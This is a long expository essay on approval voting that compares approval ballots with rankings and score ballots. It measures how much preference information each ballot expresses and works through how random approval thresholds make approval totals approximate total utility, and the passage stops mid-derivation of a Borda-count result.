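# Expressiveness of approval ballots: whether yes-or-no votes carry enough preference information in aggregate

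## Approval ballots, rankings, scores and what they are meant to report

A voting method combines a ballot, which limits what each voter can express, with a rule that turns the ballots into a winner. In approval voting, the voter marks each candidate yes or no, with no limit on the number of yeses, and the candidate with the most yeses wins. The ballot is quick to fill in and easy to count, but a voter who marks two candidates yes cannot show which she prefers or by how much. The same is true of the candidates she marks no. Since the 1970s, social choice theorists (the economists, mathematicians and political scientists who study group decisions) have argued over whether this missing detail matters once thousands of ballots are added up.

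### Three kinds of ballot

In many public elections, voters can express even less, because they can only choose a single name. Delemazure (2025), in *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis*, opens with a French voter who can't decide between two presidential candidates and puts both names in the envelope, which spoils his vote. Delemazure blames such narrow ballots for several familiar election problems, including similar candidates splitting their support, and describes approval ballots, rankings and scores as three richer formats.

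On a ranking ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order. Two of the many ways to count rankings matter here. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet compared the candidates two at a time. If more voters rank A above B than B above A, A has a pairwise majority over B, and a candidate with a pairwise majority over every rival is the Condorcet winner. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda gave each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot, and elected whoever had the most points. The two methods can elect different candidates from the same ballots. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. One candidate wins all three of her pairwise contests, the closest by 11 to 10, but loses the Borda count by 38 points to 44.

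On a score ballot, the voter gives each candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. An approval ballot is arithmetically a score ballot that allows only 0 and 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither an approval ballot nor a ranking can be derived from the other, because approving takes a "threshold of acceptance" that no ranking supplies. A voter who ranks A over B over C might approve A alone or both A and B, and approving both doesn't show which one the voter prefers. The approval ballot therefore carries some information that a ranking lacks, though exactly what is open to dispute. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, note that in committee elections a yes has a fairly clear meaning, while a missing yes may come from a voter who opposes the candidate or from one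 who has no view. Theorists also disagree about what an election should ask voters for, as Ceron and Gonzalez point out in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*.

### Utilities and thresholds

Identifying what a ballot leaves out requires a fuller description of the voter than any ballot gives. The usual description assigns each candidate a utility, a number for how good that candidate's victory would be for the voter. Utilities are scaled here so that her worst candidate gets 0 and her best gets 1. The gap between two candidates' utilities is the intensity of her preference between them. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) proposes a ballot between a ranking and a score, on which a voter can indicate that she likes one candidate *much* more than the next, because asking people for exact numbers is often impractical.

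The 0-to-1 scale assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to every voter, whether she thinks the wrong result would be a catastrophe or sees little difference between the candidates. With only two candidates, the scale removes all information about intensity, since every voter has one candidate at 1 and the other at 0. With a third candidate, it can show intensity, but only as the size of one gap relative to another.

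*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) models a voter as a set of utilities between 0 and 1 plus a personal threshold, and the voter approves every candidate whose utility reaches it. Two voters with identical utilities can therefore cast different ballots. No threshold produces a ballot that approves a voter's first and third choices but not her second. A ballot is sincere if it never approves a candidate while rejecting another whom the voter likes better. A voter who ranks A over B over C can sincerely approve A alone or both A and B, because sincerity rules out misreporting the order but leaves the choice of threshold to her.

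(The word has a narrower use too. Robert Weber, in his own article *Approval Voting*, calls voters sincere when they approve exactly the candidates who are above average for them, which picks out one threshold per voter.)

### Where approval voting came from

The practice is much older than the theory. Brams and Fishburn (2003), in *Going from Theory to Practice*, trace it to Venice and to papal elections from the 13th century on. Several people independently devised its modern form. One described it in a pamphlet that Universal Workshop's *Approval Voting* page dates to 1968, but which was not published until 1977. Weber, who seems to have coined the name, was a graduate student in New York in 1970 when a Conservative won the state's Senate seat with 39 percent of the vote while two more liberal candidates split the rest. Weber proposed approval voting to prevent that kind of result. Scientific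 societies began adopting it in the late 1980s, and a few American cities now use it to elect their mayors.

*Approval Voting* (1978), by the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn, made the method a research subject. It compared approval voting with every other one-round system that lets people vote for some number of candidates without ranking them, such as voting for one, for exactly two, or for one or two. Its cleanest results concern dichotomous preferences. A voter has these if she sorts the candidates into two groups, prefers one group to the other, and likes all the candidates within each group equally.

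For such a voter the yes-or-no ballot loses nothing, and the proof is short. Say that one ballot dominates another if it serves the voter at least as well however everyone else votes, and better in at least one case. Brams and Fishburn show that, under approval voting, the ballots that nothing dominates are exactly those that include all of the voter's favourites and none of her least-liked candidates. If she has only two groups, that leaves a single ballot: yes to the upper group, no to the lower. Now suppose every voter is like this and votes this way. Someone who prefers A to B must have A in the upper group and B in the lower, so she approves A and not B. Someone indifferent between them approves both or neither. It follows that A gets more yeses than B exactly when more voters prefer A to B. The candidates with the most yeses are then precisely those whom nobody beats by pairwise majority,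 and at least one such candidate always exists, because dichotomous preferences can't produce a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. (The theorem allows ties, so "the Condorcet winner" may be several candidates who tie with one another.)

No other system in the comparison has this property. Brams and Fishburn show how vote-for-one fails in an example with 21 voters. One voter likes only A, ten like only B, and ten like A and C equally. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 to 10 and C by 1 to 0. Approval voting elects A with 11 yeses against 10 for each of the others. Under vote-for-one, the ten who like A and C must choose between them, and if just two choose C, A drops to nine votes and B wins with ten.

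Under dichotomous preferences, the candidate with the most approvals also has the highest total utility, because each voter's utilities are all 0 or 1 and the number of yeses equals their sum. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) proves that, in this case, a candidate wins or ties every pairwise contest if and only if no other candidate has a higher total. Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, list eight sets of properties that single out approval voting in the same setting.

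Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, think real voters are unlikely to have strictly dichotomous preferences. In 1984 the political scientist Richard Niemi had already shown that approval voting loses several of its attractive properties when preferences depart even slightly from two groups, and Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen took the argument further in 1988. Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill replied that much of the literature had never needed voters to have dichotomous preferences, only to be able to choose a threshold.

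That reply is fair, because a voter who can choose a threshold can fill in an approval ballot honestly. But having a threshold is a much weaker condition, and it doesn't restore the theorem. Barbaro and Kurella describe a voter who rates six candidates 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and sets her threshold just below 0.9. She can easily fill in a ballot that is consistent with her ratings, but it treats the candidate she rates 0.8 the same as the one she rates 0.1.

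### A hundred voters and three candidates

A small example shows what can happen when voters distinguish more than two levels of preference. Sixty voters like A best and B nearly as much. Forty like B best, C a little, and A not at all.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the sixty | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the forty | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total utility over all hundred | 60 | 88 | 12 |

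A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 in pairwise contests, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the sixty barely care whether they get A or B, while the forty care a great deal. B is the utilitarian winner, with the largest total utility, 88 against A's 60. B would also win with honest score ballots from 0 to 10, by 880 to 600. In this example, B would win a Borda count of plain rankings too, by 140 points to 120, because nobody ranks B last and forty people rank A last.

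The winner under approval voting depends on where the sixty draw the line. Suppose the forty approve only B. If each of the sixty sets a threshold above 0.8, they approve only A, and A wins by 60 to 40. If they set it lower, they approve A and B, and B wins by 100 to 60. Nobody's opinion of any candidate differs between the two cases. Both ballots are sincere, and neither dominates the other. Weber's rule of approving the above-average candidates would put the line at 0.6 for the sixty and elect B, but the ballot paper has no instruction to use the average. B overtakes A once more than twenty of the sixty approve B as well as A.

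### Which ballots count between two candidates

The arithmetic behind this holds for any approval election. A's total consists of the people who approve A and not B, plus those who approve both. B's total consists of the people who approve B and not A, plus, again, those who approve both. Subtract one from the other and the shared part disappears:

*A's lead over B = (voters who approve A and not B) − (voters who approve B and not A).*

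A ballot that approves both candidates or neither doesn't change the difference between their totals. If 60 voters approve only A and 40 approve only B, A leads by 60 − 40 = 20. If the 60 approve both instead, B leads by 40.

A pairwise majority count includes everyone who prefers one of the two candidates, however slightly. If ballots are sincere, the approval lead reflects only the voters whose threshold falls between the two. Under dichotomous preferences these are the same people, which is all that the proof above relied on. Otherwise the approval lead leaves out some voters with a real preference, and the effect of leaving them out depends on who they are. They might or might not be mostly people who hardly care, though they would tend to be if thresholds fell at random along the utility scale.

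An approval count can even miss a preference that every voter shares. If the sixty approve only A, as before, and the forty lower their threshold to approve C as well as B, every ballot is still sincere. All hundred voters prefer B to C, but the two tie at 40 approvals each because the sixty rejected both and the forty approved both.

### What "enough information" could mean

People who ask whether approval ballots carry enough information often have different tests in mind, and an election can pass one while failing another.

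One standard, called here the expression standard, is whether a voter can state her view on a single ballot. Approval ballots fail it for anyone who sees three or more levels among the candidates, and adding voters doesn't help because the standard applies to each ballot separately. Rankings also fail it because they don't record strength of preference. Each of the sixty voters would submit the same ranking if B were worth 0.01 to them instead of 0.8.

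The majority standard requires the totals to rank each pair of candidates as a pairwise majority would. In the example, the 60 to 40 result meets this standard. The 100 to 60 result fails because it places B above A when sixty of the hundred voters prefer A.

Under the welfare standard, the totals should identify the utilitarian winner, so the verdicts are reversed, and 100 to 60 passes while 60 to 40 fails. Weber supports this standard by arguing that before the nominations are in, a voter doesn't know whether she will end up in a lukewarm majority or a passionate minority, so she would want a system that tends to elect the candidate with the highest average utility. The same article measures success as the share of the possible gain over picking a candidate at random. For these hundred voters, a random pick yields 53.3 units of utility on average and B yields 88, so electing A, at 60, captures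 about a fifth of the possible gain. Weber also concedes that in a single two-candidate election no system can achieve this ideal if people vote in their own interest, because a majority will vote for the candidate it prefers even if the preference is slight.

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, scored each system separately on how often it elected the Condorcet candidate and on the average utility of its winners. Arguments about approval voting often don't separate these two standards. When B beats A by 100 approvals to 60 but the same hundred voters prefer A by 60 to 40, one person says the totals have recovered the strength of feeling that individual ballots couldn't express, and another says they have hidden A's majority. The two agree on every fact about the voters, and a more detailed ballot wouldn't settle their disagreement, because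 even if every voter's utilities were known, the majority would still prefer A and B would still have the higher total utility. A third person may accept either standard and ask only whether the same voters, wanting to win, would have given any more information on a ranking or score ballot.

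## How much a single ballot can express

The expression standard applies to one ballot at a time, so researchers can measure a ballot's expressiveness before anyone votes. Whether an approval ballot expresses more or less than a ranking depends on which of several measures they use.

### Counting the possible ballots

The simplest measure is the number of different ballots a voter could cast. With m candidates, there are 2^m possible approval ballots. Approving everyone adds one to every total, so it has the same effect on the winner as approving no one, and 2^m − 1 ballots differ in effect. There are m! strict rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). If voters instead score each candidate from 0 to s, there are (s + 1)^m possible ballots. Adding a point to every candidate's score doesn't affect the winner, so (s + 1)^m − s^m of these ballots differ in effect, which equals the approval figure when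 s is 1.

The base-2 logarithm of each count of possible ballots gives its size in bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify one ballot.

| Candidates | Approval ballots | Strict rankings | Scores from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 (2.8 bits) | 6 (2.6 bits) | 331 (8.4 bits) |
| 4 | 15 (3.9 bits) | 24 (4.6 bits) | 4,641 (12.2 bits) |
| 10 | 1,023 (10.0 bits) | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) | about 15.9 billion (33.9 bits) |

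With three candidates, an approval ballot can carry slightly more information than a ranking. With four or more, it carries less, and the gap widens as candidates are added, because each new candidate adds about one bit to an approval ballot, while an eleventh candidate adds 3.5 bits to a ranking. Rankings eventually carry more information than any fixed rating scale for the same reason, though they don't exceed a 0-to-10 scale until there are 28 candidates.

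Bits measure only how much information a ballot could carry, whether or not that information is about the candidates. Asking for the voter's favourite colour, for example, would raise the number of bits. Voters may also leave most of the capacity unused. If everyone in a ten-candidate election approves exactly one candidate, only ten distinct ballots are used, and each carries at most 3.3 bits. A ballot with a high capacity may also be too difficult for voters to complete. Delemazure cites the 1983 Australian Senate election in New South Wales, where voters had to rank all 62 candidates and 11.1 percent of the ballots were invalid. Such a ranking could carry 284 bits, compared with 62 for an approval ballot.

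### Pairs that a voter puts in order

A more concrete measure is the number of pairs of candidates that a voter puts in order. A strict ranking of m candidates orders all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A voter who approves k candidates orders k(m − k) pairs, because she places each approved candidate above each of the others.

A voter orders a pair of candidates on an approval ballot only when she approves one and not the other. With four candidates there are six pairs, and she orders three of them by approving one candidate, four by approving two, and three by approving three. With ten candidates there are 45 pairs, and she orders 9 by approving one, 21 by approving three and 25 by approving five. For an even number m of candidates, the largest share of pairs she can order is m/(2(m − 1)), which is 56 percent for ten candidates and falls towards half as m grows. Adding a third grade to the ballot would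 raise the maximum for ten candidates from 25 pairs to 33, which she would reach by sorting them into groups of four, three and three.

The number of pairs a ballot orders is more closely related to the election result than a count of bits, because a voter affects the gap between two candidates' totals only if she approves one and not the other. But some pairs matter more than others. If only two of the ten candidates can win, a voter who approves five candidates, including both front-runners, orders 25 pairs but can't affect which front-runner wins. A voter who approves one front-runner and nobody else orders only nine pairs, but one of them is the pair of front-runners, so her ballot can affect the result.

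Voters also care more about some pairs of candidates than others. Suppose a voter's utilities for four candidates are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If she approves the top two, her ballot orders four of the six pairs, or 67 percent. The two pairs it leaves out have gaps of only 0.1 each, so when pairs are weighted by their utility gaps, the ballot covers 3.6 out of 3.8, or 95 percent. If she approves only her favourite, the weighted coverage drops to 53 percent. With evenly spaced utilities, approving the top two would cover 80 percent. Counting all pairs equally can therefore understate how much an approval ballot expresses, at least when the voter puts her threshold in a wide gap.

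### Why neither ballot contains the other

A ranking orders more pairs of candidates than an approval ballot does, but it can't replace one because it doesn't show which candidates the voter approves of. Approvals don't determine the ranking either, since a voter who approves only A may prefer B to C or C to B.

An approval ballot usually leaves more uncertainty about a voter's ranking than the ranking leaves about the ballot. A ballot with k yeses among m candidates is compatible with k!(m − k)! strict rankings, while a ranking is compatible with m − 1 sincere ballots that contain at least one yes and one no. With ten candidates and five yeses, the ballot leaves 14,400 possible rankings, or 13.8 bits of uncertainty. The ranking leaves nine possible ballots, or 3.2 bits, because it doesn't show where the voter drew the line between yes and no.

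The value of approval ballots depends on what the threshold between yes and no means. Delemazure points out that approvals can express real indifference, which a full ranking cannot, and treats both formats as special cases of a ranking with ties. On this reading, a yes for A alone puts A first and leaves B and C tied. That is accurate if the voter is indifferent between B and C. But she may prefer B to C and approve only A because she finds only A acceptable. With a ranking with ties, she could put B above C but could not show that she would be unhappy with either. She needs a ballot that asks for both a ranking and an approval threshold. Brams and Remzi Sanver proposed one in 2009, and Delemazure studies it as the approval-ordinal ballot.

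### Distance between a ballot and an opinion

Other measures gauge how close a ballot can come to the voter's opinion. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira (2023), in *The expressive power of voting rules*, treat every ballot as a ranking with ties and count the changes needed to turn it into the voter's real ranking, a count called the Kemeny distance. When a voter has strict preferences and votes sincerely, each pair she leaves unordered adds one to the distance, so if she approves k of m candidates, it is m(m − 1)/2 − k(m − k). With ten candidates, the best approval ballot is 20 away from her opinion and a vote for one candidate is 36 away. With three candidates, both are 1 away. Approving a second candidate then only changes which pair she leaves tied, so by this measure approval voting is no more expressive than vote-for-one in a three-candidate race.

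In a May 2020 experiment, 1,977 people in the UK were asked about three policies for ending the first Covid lockdown. They first ranked the policies, with ties allowed, knowing that this ranking wouldn't count. They then voted under a randomly chosen method. The vote matched the earlier ranking exactly for 2.3 percent of people under vote-for-one, 7.5 percent under approval voting, and 72 percent on a hybrid ballot that accepts either a Borda ranking or approvals. Approval votes rarely matched because a yes-or-no ballot on three policies always ties at least two of them, and few participants had ranked any policies as tied. The hybrid ballot could express every possible ordering of the three policies, including ties, so the remaining 28 percent could have reported their stated ranking but didn't, out of strategy or inattention.

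The Kemeny distance understates how much an approval ballot expresses, because it counts a voter who leaves out a preference between two candidates as saying they are equal. It also ignores the information in where she draws the line between candidates she approves and those she doesn't.

Aragones, Gilboa and Weiss (2009), in *Making Statements and Approval Voting*, measure distance in political positions instead of rankings. In their model people vote only to make a statement. Each party has a position on each of n issues, +1 for and −1 against. A voter who approves several parties makes a statement equal to the average of their positions, and a blank ballot counts as a row of zeros. If w is the voter's own position, she chooses the ballot that minimises

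*‖ average position of the approved parties − w ‖,*

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If the zeros come closest, she abstains. She stays at home because nothing she could state would represent her, however easy it is to vote.

In one example, the two issues are free trade and legal abortion. One party supports both, and the other opposes free trade but supports legal abortion. A voter at (0, 0.8) has no view on trade and favours legal abortion. Under vote-for-one, she abstains because a vote for either party would express a position 1.02 away from her own, while a blank ballot is only 0.8 away. If she can approve both parties, their views on trade cancel out and her ballot expresses the position (0, 1), which is only 0.2 away.

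The same cancellation explains the general results, which assume that voters, too, take a firm side on every issue. If a voter disagrees with a party on d of the n issues, her squared distance from it is 4d, while her squared distance from silence is n. She therefore votes for a single party only if she disagrees with it on fewer than a quarter of the issues. The number of parties needed for every voter to take part grows exponentially with the number of issues under vote-for-one, whereas four well-placed parties are always enough under approval voting. Aragones and colleagues also place n parties at random on n issues. As n increases, the probability that a voter takes part tends to 0 under vote-for-one and to 1 under approval voting. With many random parties to choose from, she can approve those that agree with her on slightly more than half the issues, and their other positions largely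 cancel, leaving the slight agreement.

These results favor approval ballots only by a low standard, which a ballot can meet by expressing a view on a single issue. Suppose two of the four parties agree on the first issue and disagree on all the others, and each of the other two parties is the exact opposite of one of them. Every voter can approve the pair that shares her view of the first issue, and that pair's positions on the other issues cancel to zero. Her squared distance falls from n to n − 1, so she votes, even though with a hundred issues her ballot expresses only one of her hundred opinions.

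Klein (2020), in *Expressive voting, graded interests and participation*, objects to the averaging itself. Klein imagines a voter who leans mildly one way or the other on four domestic issues and has no view on five foreign ones. One extreme party supports everything on the list, another opposes everything, and some moderate parties share her leanings on the domestic issues. Each moderate party is 2.6 away from her and each extreme party is 3.1 away. But the two extremes average out to zero on every issue, which is only 0.67 away, so in the model she approves only those two. If every voter were like her, an extreme party would win and they would all get the result they liked least. A blank ballot also stands for zero on every issue, so she might just as well stay at home, but a tenth issue that she and every party fully support would break the tie in the extremists' favour. Klein also argues,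 in an earlier paper, *Expressive Voting*, that an election with one winner gives voters no reason to think in terms of coalitions, and that real coalitions don't compromise halfway on every issue.

Klein's alternative is a threshold for each party separately. Let v_i, between −1 and 1, record which side the voter takes on issue i and how much she cares, and let p_i be the party's position, +1 or −1. She approves the party if

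*Σ v_i p_i ≥ t · Σ |v_i|.*

With t at 0, a voter approves any party that agrees with her on at least half of the issues, weighted by how much she cares about them. With t at 0.2, she requires 60 percent. Raising the threshold removes most of approval voting's advantage. When voters require only half, two parties with opposite programmes are enough to ensure that everyone votes. When they require any fixed share above half, the number of parties needed to guarantee that nobody abstains grows exponentially with the number of issues, just as it does under vote-for-one. If parties are placed at random, the probability that a voter votes tends to 1 when half is enough and to 0 when more is required, as the number of issues grows. This is because a random party agrees with a voter on close to half of a long list of issues and hardly ever on 60 percent. Klein stresses that this is a worst case,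 and that a voter who cares mainly about one issue will almost certainly find a party to approve.

Score ballots do no better in the model unless one of the boundaries between grades lies exactly at half agreement. Klein counts a voter as having something to express if she would give at least two parties different grades. With a boundary at half agreement and at least three issues, n + 1 well-placed parties can guarantee this for every voter. Without that boundary, the number of parties needed is again exponential, however many grades the ballot offers.

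The only direct evidence on turnout here comes from the lockdown experiment, and it doesn't show the large effect that Aragones and colleagues predict. Participants who wanted their vote to count had to answer 25 more questions, which took a few minutes. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira found no significant difference in how many did so under vote-for-one, approval voting and the hybrid ballot. They told two further groups about all three methods before the vote. In those groups, 83 percent of people with the hybrid ballot registered their vote, against 77 percent with vote-for-one. No group given this information voted by approval, so it is unknown whether approval ballots would have had a similar effect.

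### Expression as a right

Some philosophers value expression whether or not it raises turnout. Vandamme (2023), in *The Right to Expressive Voting Methods*, argues that voting is a substitute for hearing every citizen's opinion in full, which a democracy would do if it had unlimited time. On this view, limited time doesn't require ballots to be as crude as possible. If officials can collect a fuller opinion quickly, simultaneously and transparently, citizens have a claim to the fuller ballot unless there is a more important reason against it.

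Vandamme argues that what a ballot can express matters even though citizens can already write, protest and petition, because governments can ignore all of those but have to count votes, and because voting is the most accessible way for many people to take part.

The argument supports approval voting over vote-for-one. A voter can still approve just one candidate, but she can also back an outsider without giving up her influence over the main contenders. Vandamme gives the example of a referendum on a basic income with a "no" and three versions of "yes". If people may choose only one option, "no" wins with 30 percent because the other 70 percent split 25, 23 and 22. If those 70 percent could approve every version they preferred to nothing, each version could beat "no" by 70 to 30.

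Vandamme also complains that when a voter reluctantly picks the lesser evil, the winner treats her vote as enthusiastic support. Approval voting addresses this complaint less well. A ballot with several grades would let her give the lesser evil a poor mark and everyone else a worse one. With only yes and no, she must either endorse someone she dislikes or give up her say between the two evils. Vandamme calls approval voting the least expressive of the evaluative methods, in which voters assess each candidate separately, but places these methods as a whole above rankings. This is defensible for long grading scales but doubtful for approval ballots. An approval ballot shows where the voter draws the line between approval and disapproval, which a ranking doesn't, but it omits most of her order of preference.

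Vandamme doesn't think the right overrides all other considerations. The basic income vote offers more choices than a yes-or-no referendum but represents the public worse, which Vandamme considers reason enough to reject it.

### What reaches the result

Some of what a voter marks on a ballot may have no effect on who wins. If officials collect full rankings of ten candidates but count only the first choices, each ballot can carry about 22 bits, but each voter can affect the result in only ten different ways.

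In mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions and other joint decisions, Michael Benisch, Tuomas Sandholm and Norman Sadeh measure expressiveness by counting the ways one participant can affect the outcome. Nobody seems to have applied this measure to approval ballots, but doing so is easy. If two ballots count as the same when they lead to the same winner whatever everyone else does, a voter facing ten candidates has 1,023 distinct options under approval voting, about 3.6 million under the Borda count, and 11 under vote-for-one if she may leave the ballot blank. Benisch, Sandholm and Sadeh tie greater expressiveness to more efficient outcomes, but Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-expressiveness tradeoffs in mechanism design*, point out that limiting what participants can report sometimes has benefits.

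Ceron and Gonzalez work in the opposite direction. They let voters submit ballots of any kind, including rankings and scores, and ask which conditions on the result would reduce them all to yes or no. Three conditions are enough:

- If two separate groups of voters would both elect a candidate, the groups together elect that candidate too.
- The method favours no candidate and no voter.
- One additional voter can never replace all the previous winners.

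Any method that meets these conditions in effect turns each ballot into a list of endorsed candidates and elects whoever has the most endorsements. Approval voting is the only such method that also meets two further conditions. First, every ballot must have an opposite that cancels it and leaves all the candidates tied, which rules out vote-for-one without blank ballots. Second, a voter who can endorse a group of candidates must be able to endorse any smaller group within it, so that nobody endorses several candidates only because the ballot doesn't allow fewer.

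The Borda count and score voting fail only the condition about an additional voter. Suppose A leads B by three points on a 0-to-10 scale. A new voter gives B ten points and A none, so B wins by seven. Under approval voting, one ballot changes a lead by at most one vote, so a sole leader can be tied but not overtaken. Ceron and Gonzalez present the condition as a democratic safeguard against one person overruling the majority, but it is more demanding than that. Three points is less than a third of what one voter can contribute on that scale, and anyone who wants the count to register such small leads has a good reason to reject the condition. For those who accept it, finer ballots can't improve the choice of winner, though Ceron and Gonzalez cite experimental evidence that voters value them even when the count ignores the extra detail.

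In *Expressiveness*, Shentrup argues that expressiveness means something only when measured in the election result, rather than on the ballot, and that by this test score voting is only marginally more expressive than approval voting. Shentrup also defends approval voting in *Actually, approval voting beats RCV. (A rebuttal.)*, this time against instant-runoff voting, which counts rankings by eliminating the weakest candidate round by round.

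Shentrup is right that capacity alone proves little, as the example of rankings counted only by first choice shows. But measuring expressiveness by the election result changes what the word means. If score and approval ballots always elected the same person, Shentrup would have to call them equally expressive, even though a voter who wanted to give the lesser evil a low score would still find the approval ballot inadequate. Expressiveness would then mean how good the winner is, which depends on whether winners are judged by a majority or a welfare standard. The claim that scores add only a little would have to be tested on who gets elected, for example through distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the winner's.

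## The case that lost detail returns in the total

An approval ballot cannot show that a voter rates B at 0.8. But suppose a thousand voters all rate B at 0.8, and about 800 of them approve B. The total then roughly indicates how much these voters like B. If that happens in general, approval ballots can fail the expression standard and still produce totals that contain the missing detail.

About 800 of the thousand will approve B if voters with the same opinions set different thresholds for approval. Some approve anyone they could live with, while others approve only candidates they would be delighted to see win. The averaging argument depends on these differences, because they turn strength of preference into numbers of votes. In the example of the hundred voters, the freedom to choose a threshold looked like a defect because it allowed the same opinions to elect either A or B.

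### From utilities to votes

Suppose each voter's threshold falls at random between 0 and 1, with every point on the scale equally likely. She approves candidate a if her threshold is no higher than u(a), her utility for a. The thresholds that lead to a yes make up a fraction u(a) of the scale, so

*chance that she approves a = u(a).*

Suppose each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every candidate, and approves those whose utility exceeds a threshold she draws uniformly at random from that range. She then approves a candidate with utility 0.8 with probability 0.8, and one with utility 0.3 with probability 0.3. If the same voters repeated the election many times with new thresholds, a candidate's average number of approvals would approach the sum of the voters' utilities for that candidate.

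The same reasoning works for pairs of candidates. A voter applies one threshold to everyone, so if she prefers a to b, she never approves b while rejecting a. She approves a and rejects b only when her threshold falls in the gap between them:

*chance that she approves a but not b = u(a) − u(b).*

Since a ballot affects the lead only when it approves one of the two and not the other,

*expected lead of a over b = Σ [u_i(a) − u_i(b)],*

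where the sum runs over all voters and u_i(a) is voter i's utility for a. A voter who sees a gap of 0.05 between the two candidates affects the lead in one election out of twenty. A voter who sees a gap of 0.9 affects it in nine out of ten. Each of them has only one vote to add, but the voter who cares more adds it more often.

This derivation works for any utilities, because only the thresholds have to be random. Voters can hold any mixture of opinions, including the same opinions as their families or parties.

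In the running example, each of the sixty voters always approves A and approves B with probability 0.8. Each of the forty always approves B, never approves A, and approves C with probability 0.3. On average, A gets 60 yeses, B gets 88 and C gets 12, and these averages equal the total utilities. All hundred voters prefer B to C. One sincere set of ballots left those two tied, but on average B leads C by 76.

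These averages weight voters by the intensity of their preferences instead of counting them equally. A loses despite having the pairwise majority, because the sixty voters who prefer A add only 60 × 0.2 = 12 to its side, while the forty who prefer B add 40 to B's. The averaging argument therefore supports approval voting under the welfare standard but counts against it under the majority standard. The conflict is clearer in a larger electorate. With 6,000 and 4,000 voters of the same two types, B wins by about 2,800 votes although a majority prefers A.

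Much of the lost detail is also missing from the total. If a candidate gets 80 yeses from a hundred voters, all hundred might rate her at 0.8, or 80 might rate her at 1 and the other 20 at 0. The welfare standard treats these electorates alike because their ratings add up to the same total. But the number of yeses doesn't show how many voters find her intolerable.

### Ten voters and a hundred

The result of a single election will differ from the average, typically by about one standard deviation. In the contest between A and B, each of the forty always adds one vote to B's lead, while each of the sixty subtracts one with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. B's lead averages 28 votes, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.1. A would win only if more than 40 of the sixty rejected B, and on average 12 do. The chance that A ties or wins is below one in a hundred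 trillion.

With ten voters, six of one type and four of the other, B leads by 2.8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The probability that A wins, which requires at least five of the six to reject B, is 0.16 percent. The probability of a tie, which requires exactly four of the six to reject B, is 1.5 percent. Even a committee this small would therefore almost always elect B.

But the totals in this example are far apart. If B is worth only 0.4 to the larger group, the total utilities for a hundred voters are 64 for B and 60 for A, and chance matters much more.

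| Value of B to the larger group | Voters | B's average lead | Standard deviation | B wins | Tie | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 28 | 3.1 | nearly always | almost never | almost never |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 45.6% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 82.1% | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 40 | 12.0 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

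Honest score ballots, if the scale is fine enough to show these utilities, would always elect B in every row. Approval ballots are simpler but introduce random error. This error matters less as the electorate grows, because the average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of that number. In the worst case, where every voter sees a gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other, identifying the better of two candidates with 99 percent reliability takes about 135 voters if the candidates' average utilities differ by 0.1, and about 13,500 if they differ by 0.01.

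### When some thresholds are likelier than others

An even spread of thresholds is a special case. In general, let F(t) be the probability that a voter's threshold is at or below t. She approves a with probability F(u(a)), and the expected lead becomes

*expected lead of a over b = Σ [F(u_i(a)) − F(u_i(b))].*

When thresholds are uniformly distributed, F(t) = t and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With any other F, the count adds up utilities on an unevenly stretched scale. A small difference in utility produces a large difference in votes where many thresholds lie close together, but even a wide gap produces hardly any where thresholds are few.

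B's victory in the running example holds under a wide range of threshold distributions. B stays ahead on average as long as F(0.8) is above one third, so that more than twenty of the sixty can be expected to approve B. In other electorates, the result is more sensitive to the distribution. Suppose a hundred voters belong to two camps of fifty, and each voter gives their own camp's leader a utility of 1, the rival leader 0, and a compromise candidate 0.6. The compromise has the highest total utility, 60 against 50 for each leader, and wins under uniform thresholds. If each voter instead draws two uniform thresholds and uses the higher one, voters become stricter and F(0.6) falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The compromise then gets 36 approvals on average and loses to both leaders, who still get 50.

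Lenient voters cause the opposite mistake. If everyone values the compromise at only 0.4, the leaders have more total utility than the compromise, 50 to 40. But if each voter uses the lower of two random thresholds, she approves the compromise with probability 0.64, and it wins with about 64 approvals. Lenient thresholds favour candidates whom nobody minds much over those whom some voters love and others hate, and strict thresholds do the reverse.

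Knowing F wouldn't be enough to undo the stretching. Under the strict rule, 36 yeses might come from a hundred voters who rate a candidate at 0.6, for a total utility of 60, or from 36 voters who rate her at 1 and 64 who rate her at 0, for a total of 36. If every voter used the same threshold, say 0.5, a candidate's total would be the number of voters who rate her at least that high. A rating of 0.51 would then count as much as a rating of 1, however many people voted.

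### Random numbers of approvals and the Borda count

A similar argument works for voters who have only a ranking in mind. MacIver, in *The Borda Count as a Randomized Limit of Approval Voting*, has each voter rank m candidates, choose a number from 1 to m − 1 at random, and approve that many from the top. The candidate in place r gets a yes if the number is at least r. Of the m − 1 possible numbers, m − r are large enough, so

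*chance of approving the candidate in place r = (m − r)/(m − 1).*

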